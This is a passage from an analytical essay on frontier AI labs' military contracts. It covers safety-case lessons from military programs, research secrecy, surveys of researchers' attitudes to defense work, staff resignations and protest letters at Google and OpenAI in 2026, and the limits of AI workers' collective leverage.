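The best-known warning about safety cases also comes from the British military. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in midair, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently finished a safety case for the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed key dangers and left about 40% of the hazards open. Because the aircraft had flown for decades, those involved assumed it was "safe anyway" and treated the safety case as paperwork. A lab that writes its own safety case for a model it has already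 decided to sell could easily make the same mistake.

### Whom military safety protects

SUBSAFE protects the people inside a submarine, not the people its torpedoes might hit. MIL-STD-882 likewise deals with mishaps, which are mostly unintentional. It covers bystanders whom a weapon injures by accident, but if a commander orders a strike on the wrong building and the weapon hits it, the weapon has worked as designed. Lawyers and intelligence officers, rather than safety engineers, are supposed to prevent that error.

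This focus suits a military better than a lab, because a lab worries largely about users deliberately harming other people. The military may even regard a lab's protection for outsiders as a hazard, for instance when a model refuses a soldier's lawful request during a battle. Some military safety rules do protect outsiders, such as people living near a base where nuclear weapons are kept. American designers must ensure that if a weapon's explosive accidentally detonates at one point, the chance of a significant nuclear explosion is below one in a million. No frontier lab has shown that its models are anywhere near that safe.

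### Secrecy and limits on open research

Military research can improve civilian AI safety only if civilians can see the results. GARD shared its findings because general lessons about fooling image software helped American companies as much as anyone. SABER can share less, because a report on how to blind a particular combat vehicle would help an enemy. Its most useful findings will probably stay secret, and labs can expect to get only the general lessons.

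*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that autonomous weapons could also make civilian research more secretive. Once armies depend on such weapons, governments will regard machine learning as a critical defense technology and may censor papers, restrict researchers' travel, bar foreign scientists and steer university funding toward military uses. The United States had already barred some Chinese researchers when the paper came out. The paper also gives the example of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States expelled early in the Cold War and who then built China's rocket program.

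Simmons-Edler and colleagues think such restrictions would fail anyway, because the code and expertise have already spread around the world and an autonomous drone needs little computing power. Their example is the V-Bat, a drone that can fly in swarms. Its onboard chip performs 100 trillion operations a second, far below the 4,800 trillion at which American export controls began at the time. They would rather protect military datasets and finished weapons software, and leave basic research open.

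That argument is strong for software on board a drone but weaker for frontier models, because controls on advanced chips could slow a rival's work on such models even if they did nothing to stop its drones.

More broadly, they predicted that governments would press civilian AI companies into defense work and that AI papers would be censored on military grounds. Events have so far supported only part of this forecast. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic two years later went well beyond the pressure they described, but there is less evidence of censorship. The labs have restricted publication themselves, for both commercial and safety reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing competition and safety.

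## Staff who leave, staff who join and what protest achieves

At least four people resigned from Google or OpenAI in 2026 and publicly gave a Pentagon agreement as a reason: Caitlin Kalinowski, Alex Turner, René Mayrhofer and Sofia Liguori. Others may have left for the same reason without saying so publicly. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) relays a BBC report from October that more Google DeepMind staff had left or were preparing to. But no lab has published figures that would show whether military work has changed who applies, who joins or who stays.

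### What surveys found

Many more AI researchers say they would resign over weapons work than have done so. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a fall 2019 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 responded. Among respondents, 58% strongly opposed other researchers in their country working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6% for military logistics. If their own organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% of respondents said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Most (59%) supported Google's exit from Project Maven, and 9% opposed it.

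A Georgetown University survey a few months later seems to contradict this. For *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies and got 160 responses. About 38% felt positive about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding, nearly 40% felt neutral and less than a quarter felt negative. A RAND survey also found that most technology workers were willing to work on Pentagon projects, according to CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*.

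The two results are compatible, because one survey asked about machines that kill and the other about a funding source. Aiken and colleagues also ran an experiment in which each respondent read about one hypothetical contract. When the contract was for predicting extreme weather to help American disaster relief, 86% were willing to work on it, compared with 42% when it was for augmented reality headsets for American soldiers in battle. Only about 20 people read each of these versions, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but willingness was clearly higher for humanitarian projects in general. Resigning was among the least popular responses to any of the contracts. People who disliked a project mostly said they would avoid working on it.

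That option is less useful to someone who works on a general-purpose model. An engineer who improves Gemini's reasoning improves it for both weather forecasters and targeting officers, and cannot find out which of them are using it on a classified network.

Both surveys had low response rates, 17% and 4%. The conference researchers who responded were more likely to work at universities than those who did not respond. In the Georgetown survey, removing references to defense from the invitation made no discernible difference to the response rate, so the subject may not have put people off. Both surveys also predate ChatGPT, the full-scale war in Ukraine and the labs' classified agreements.

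Nobody appears to have published a comparable survey of frontier lab staff since those agreements. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) found little research beyond anecdotal case studies on how ethical concerns affect companies' willingness to work with the Pentagon.

The closest recent evidence concerns people who have yet to start their careers. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Its results on military work cover the 90 who were in their final year or had just graduated, two thirds of them in Canada. Of these, 48% had no concern about the military using their labor, and 30% were concerned or strongly concerned. Respondents ranked pay first and ethics last among six considerations in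 choosing a job. Several said their comfort depended on what their own team would build. One wrote that selling cloud services to the military "would not be sufficient to stop me from applying".

While 30% of the students were themselves concerned, only 17% thought their field as a whole was. The students may have been right about their field, since the unconcerned were the largest group. But someone who expects colleagues to be indifferent has less reason to speak up.

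### Why hiring figures do not isolate the military's effect

Anthropic was good at attracting and keeping staff before it refused the Pentagon's terms. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, estimated in 2025 that Anthropic still employed 80% of its hires two years after they joined, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. If Anthropic has gained more people since February 2026, some of that gain would probably have happened without the refusal.

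The departures from Google in 2026 are just as hard to interpret. In a single week in June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, interviewed three current DeepMind engineers and one former employee about the departures. They described aggressive offers from rivals, frustration at falling behind, and a rush to join labs before they went public. One engineer, who had long been working 60-hour weeks, said people were burning out. Google was paying some staff large bonuses to stay. The employees treated the dispute over defense work as a separate source of tension.

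Shazeer's move to OpenAI gives reason to doubt that military work drove the exodus, because OpenAI had signed a classified agreement two months before Google did. Jumper's move to Anthropic fits that idea better, because Anthropic had refused the Pentagon. But Anthropic also had some of the best models and shares that employees expected to rise sharply in value, so his move fits every other explanation too.

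The labs could find out more, because they know which candidates held offers from both Anthropic and a competitor and which offer each candidate took. If these candidates suddenly began choosing Anthropic more often after February 27, 2026, but did not do so after its major model releases, that would suggest that the refusal attracted people. Exit interviews could help show why people left, provided that they felt free to answer honestly.

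### Jeff Dean's departure

On August 5, 2026, Google announced that its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving after 27 years. Many people who followed the Pentagon dispute had reason to connect it to his departure, because Dean had signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, publicly criticized mass surveillance and backed Anthropic in court. Turner had also spent months trying to get him to block Google's deal.

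The public explanation for Dean's departure did not mention the military. *Google chief scientist Jeff Dean leaves after 27 years* (Ramesh, 2026) reported that he was leaving to found Discovery Loop, a startup that aims to automate scientific and engineering experiments. Three other Google veterans joined him. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Dean was leaving on good terms and that Alphabet would invest in the startup and supply it with computing power (Herzlich, 2026, *Google’s Jeff Dean — Chief Scientist for 27 Years — Leaving*).

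Turner wrote that no public information showed Dean had left because of the deal, but that by leaving Dean had honored his pledge. The second claim is about the effect of Dean's decision, not his motive, and it depends on Turner's view that the pledge obliged its signers to leave, which is open to dispute.

Dean could have left for many other reasons. Google reorganized its AI leadership on the same day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026). Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive of Google DeepMind to chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations. Gemini 3.5 Pro, the company's next major model, had missed several release dates. Dean may also have wanted to build something new after 27 years.

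The timing is weak evidence that Dean left in protest. He stayed for more than three months after news of the agreement broke, although planning a startup with three colleagues could easily take that long. Alphabet's investment in his startup makes a bitter break unlikely but does not rule out a quiet disagreement. We can infer little from his silence, since he has a strong reason not to criticize a former employer that is funding his company. His announcement could have been nearly the same whether or not he left over the Pentagon deal.

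Dean's case therefore should not count as evidence that military work drives senior people out of labs. Whatever his motive, Google lost the only one of its top executives who had publicly taken Anthropic's side. Mayrhofer and Liguori are less famous, but their departures are much better evidence because they stated their reasons.

### Movement toward defense

Some people at the labs have moved closer to the military. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201, to advise it part-time on commercial technology. They were Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer; and Andrew Bosworth and Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officers of Meta and Palantir. OpenAI won its first large Pentagon contract the same month, which made the appointments look like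 a conflict of interest, though the Army said it would keep the four away from projects that could benefit their companies.

The appointment of four part-time officers suggests that military work had become respectable, though it will not change a lab's workforce. In 2017 Google's managers hid a Pentagon contract from most of their staff, and eight years later an OpenAI executive took an officer's oath in a public ceremony.

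Hiring for classified work probably matters more. Getting a new clearance can take many months, so a lab has good reason to recruit people who already hold one. Most of them come from the armed forces, intelligence agencies or defense contractors. A frontier lab can offer them the same problems they would work on in government, with far more computing power and far higher pay. In the Georgetown survey, the most popular benefit of Pentagon work was the chance to solve interesting problems, followed by access to unique resources. Respondents who felt positive about the work worried more about poorly resourced projects and clearance rules than about how the military would use the results.

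Patriotism attracts some people too. One student in Abdalla and colleagues' survey wrote that it would be "an honor to serve my country through my work".

These recruits will not necessarily weaken a lab's safety norms. A former targeting officer may know the law of war, and how strikes go wrong, far better than a machine-learning researcher. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, asked why the Pentagon had said nothing about test and evaluation when it bought the labs' models. The greater risk is that people with ties to the customer will be slow to report it, as some of Microsoft's employees in Israel apparently were.

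### Letters across company lines

In late February 2026, as Anthropic's deadline approached, employees of its competitors began to organize in its support. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) describes two letters. In one, labor unions and other groups representing workers at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft asked those companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands if they or the labs they invested in signed further contracts. In the other, titled "We Will Not Be Divided", employees of Google and OpenAI asked their managers not to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

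The second letter had nearly 900 signatures by March 10, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). It later passed 1,000, with more than 100 from OpenAI, a much smaller company than Google.

The letter addressed a coordination problem. Each company might have preferred to keep its limits, but none wanted to hold out while a competitor took the contract. Refusing would have been safer if each had known that the others would refuse too. But employees could speak only for themselves, and the executives who could have promised that their companies would refuse made no such promise.

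Protest is known to have changed the wording of a lab's Pentagon contract only once in 2026. On March 2, after an outcry from employees, customers and commentators, OpenAI and the Pentagon added the clause on surveillance of Americans. The employees' influence can't be separated from that of the other groups, and customers who cancelled subscriptions may have worried OpenAI more.

On March 9, hours after Anthropic sued, more than 30 OpenAI and Google employees, including Dean, filed a brief supporting the company. They signed as individuals, not for their employers. Turner had recruited Dean and eight of the 18 signers from Google DeepMind. *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards* (Zeff, 2026) quotes the brief's argument that punishing a leading American AI company would harm the country's "industrial and scientific competitiveness".

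The brief carried some weight because its signers were arguing against their employers' commercial interest. OpenAI and Google stood to gain customers if the ban on Anthropic lasted. But the brief probably had little effect on the decision, since Judge Lin relied mostly on the government's statements and procedural mistakes.

### Why petitions lost force

Roughly 5% of Google's full-time staff signed the 2018 petition against Maven. The 2026 letter against classified work had around 1,000 signatures by early May, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan. That is about 0.5% of Alphabet's current workforce of more than 180,000.

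Part of the explanation is that many employees did not know there was anything to protest. The researcher said that Google never clearly told staff it was negotiating or had signed the agreement, and that some had not heard of the letter either. Google also made organizing harder after Maven. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that the company had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Employees had also seen Google fire about 50 people in 2024 over protests against its Israeli contract.

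Some people who opposed Maven in 2018 may also have changed their minds after Russia invaded Ukraine, or grown used to military contracts. Without a new survey, nobody can tell how much of the fall in signatures is due to fear or ignorance and how much is due to agreement with the company.

But even a petition as large as the one in 2018 might have failed. Leaving Maven had done Google little harm, while Anthropic's treatment showed how much more harm a refusal could now do. The Pentagon also needed Google less, because OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to similar terms. Google's managers could tell employees that refusing would put the company at risk without depriving the military of anything.

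OpenAI's surveillance clause suggests that protest can still win contract restrictions. Google's later agreement drew much less publicity and has weaker terms. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to include some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and that Google's did not. Two contracts are too few to prove that publicity caused the difference. But if it did, a lab's employees may achieve more by making the terms public than by demanding that the lab refuse all such work.

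### Whether AI workers' power is near its peak

The journalist Garrison Lovely argues in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that AI researchers have a lot of power but will soon lose it. Researchers at the leading labs are, for now, irreplaceable in one of the world's most important industries, which is why a few of them can command enormous pay. But their job is to build systems that can do AI research. Once those systems work, companies can buy computer chips instead of hiring people, and the researchers will lose their leverage. Lovely therefore wants them to use it soon, and to stop relying on executives' promises, which tend not to hold when they conflict with a company's interests.

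Lovely can be right even if layoffs have already weakened tech workers in general, because the two claims mostly concern different people. A company that can replace an ordinary software engineer with an AI agent has less to fear from a petition, but it may still badly need the few dozen people who know how to train its next model.

Individual bargaining power does not easily become collective power, because a company can offer an irreplaceable researcher more money, and the researcher can take it. Lovely gives the example of DeepMind, whose founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, partly because they worried about what Google would do with their inventions. Google raised their pay and that of their staff, and they stayed.

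Further automation could make this worse. If 20 people could do the work of 1,000, each could do great damage to the company by leaving, but the company would find it much easier to choose 20 people who agree with it or to pay them enough to stay.

The DeepMind union is trying to make individual employees' leverage more durable. According to Lovely, participants in its planned "research strikes" would avoid work that could significantly improve Gemini but keep making minor updates so that managers would not notice. That would protect them from dismissal, but a strike puts pressure on an employer only if the employer knows what would end it. The union would therefore have to announce the strike while hiding who was taking part.

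Another weakness is that the union represents staff in London, while the engineers who spoke to Nolan in August believed Google was moving power to its headquarters in California. Google denied this and said it remained committed to London. If the engineers are right, a strike in London will hurt Google less each year, whatever happens with automation.

### When the objectors leave

A resignation can draw attention to a contract, but it also removes someone who might have opposed the next one. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organization's decline are often the first to leave, which makes it easier for the decline to continue.

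One resignation can remove many more than one signature from a later protest. In a model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978, each person joins a protest only after a certain number of others have. For example, ten researchers might all dislike a contract. The first will sign a letter alone, the second will sign once one person has, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten end up signing. If the first researcher has already resigned, nobody signs, although the other nine still dislike the contract.

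Turner, who gathered signatures and wrote to executives himself, was that kind of person at Google.

Recruitment can change a workforce's views more than resignations do. Suppose that 30 of a lab's 100 employees object to military work, and that the lab then doubles in size. If only one in ten of the new recruits objects, because other objectors apply elsewhere, the share of objectors falls from 30% to 20% with no resignations. If five of the original objectors also resign and the lab replaces them with similar recruits, the share falls to about 18%. These numbers are invented, but the labs are growing quickly, and anyone who joins OpenAI or Google now can know about its military work beforehand. In the Georgetown survey, some respondents said that concerns about the Pentagon had already affected where they chose to work.

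The same survey found that people who had worked for an employer with Pentagon contracts felt more positive about such work. This could be because people who dislike military work avoid those employers. Experience may also change people's minds, because the work turns out to be more benign than they feared or because they get used to it. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations by questioning people only once, but a lab could do so by surveying the same employees before a contract and again a year later.

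Critics can still speak out after they resign. Turner and Liguori could describe Google's internal debates in detail only because they had left, and Google promised not to enforce its non-disparagement clause after Liguori decided to break it. Some critics also stay, such as Andreas Kirsch, who called the limits in Google's agreement "meaningless weasel words" and still worked there when Nolan described the criticism in August. The union drive continued after Turner left, which is an advantage of having an organization rather than relying on one energetic person.

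Anthropic is an obvious choice for objectors who want to work on frontier models at a lab without an "any lawful use" contract. If many went there, Anthropic's managers would find it harder to give up the company's two remaining limits. But Google and OpenAI would have fewer people willing to question how the military uses their models, just as the Pentagon moves its classified work from Claude to Anthropic's competitors.
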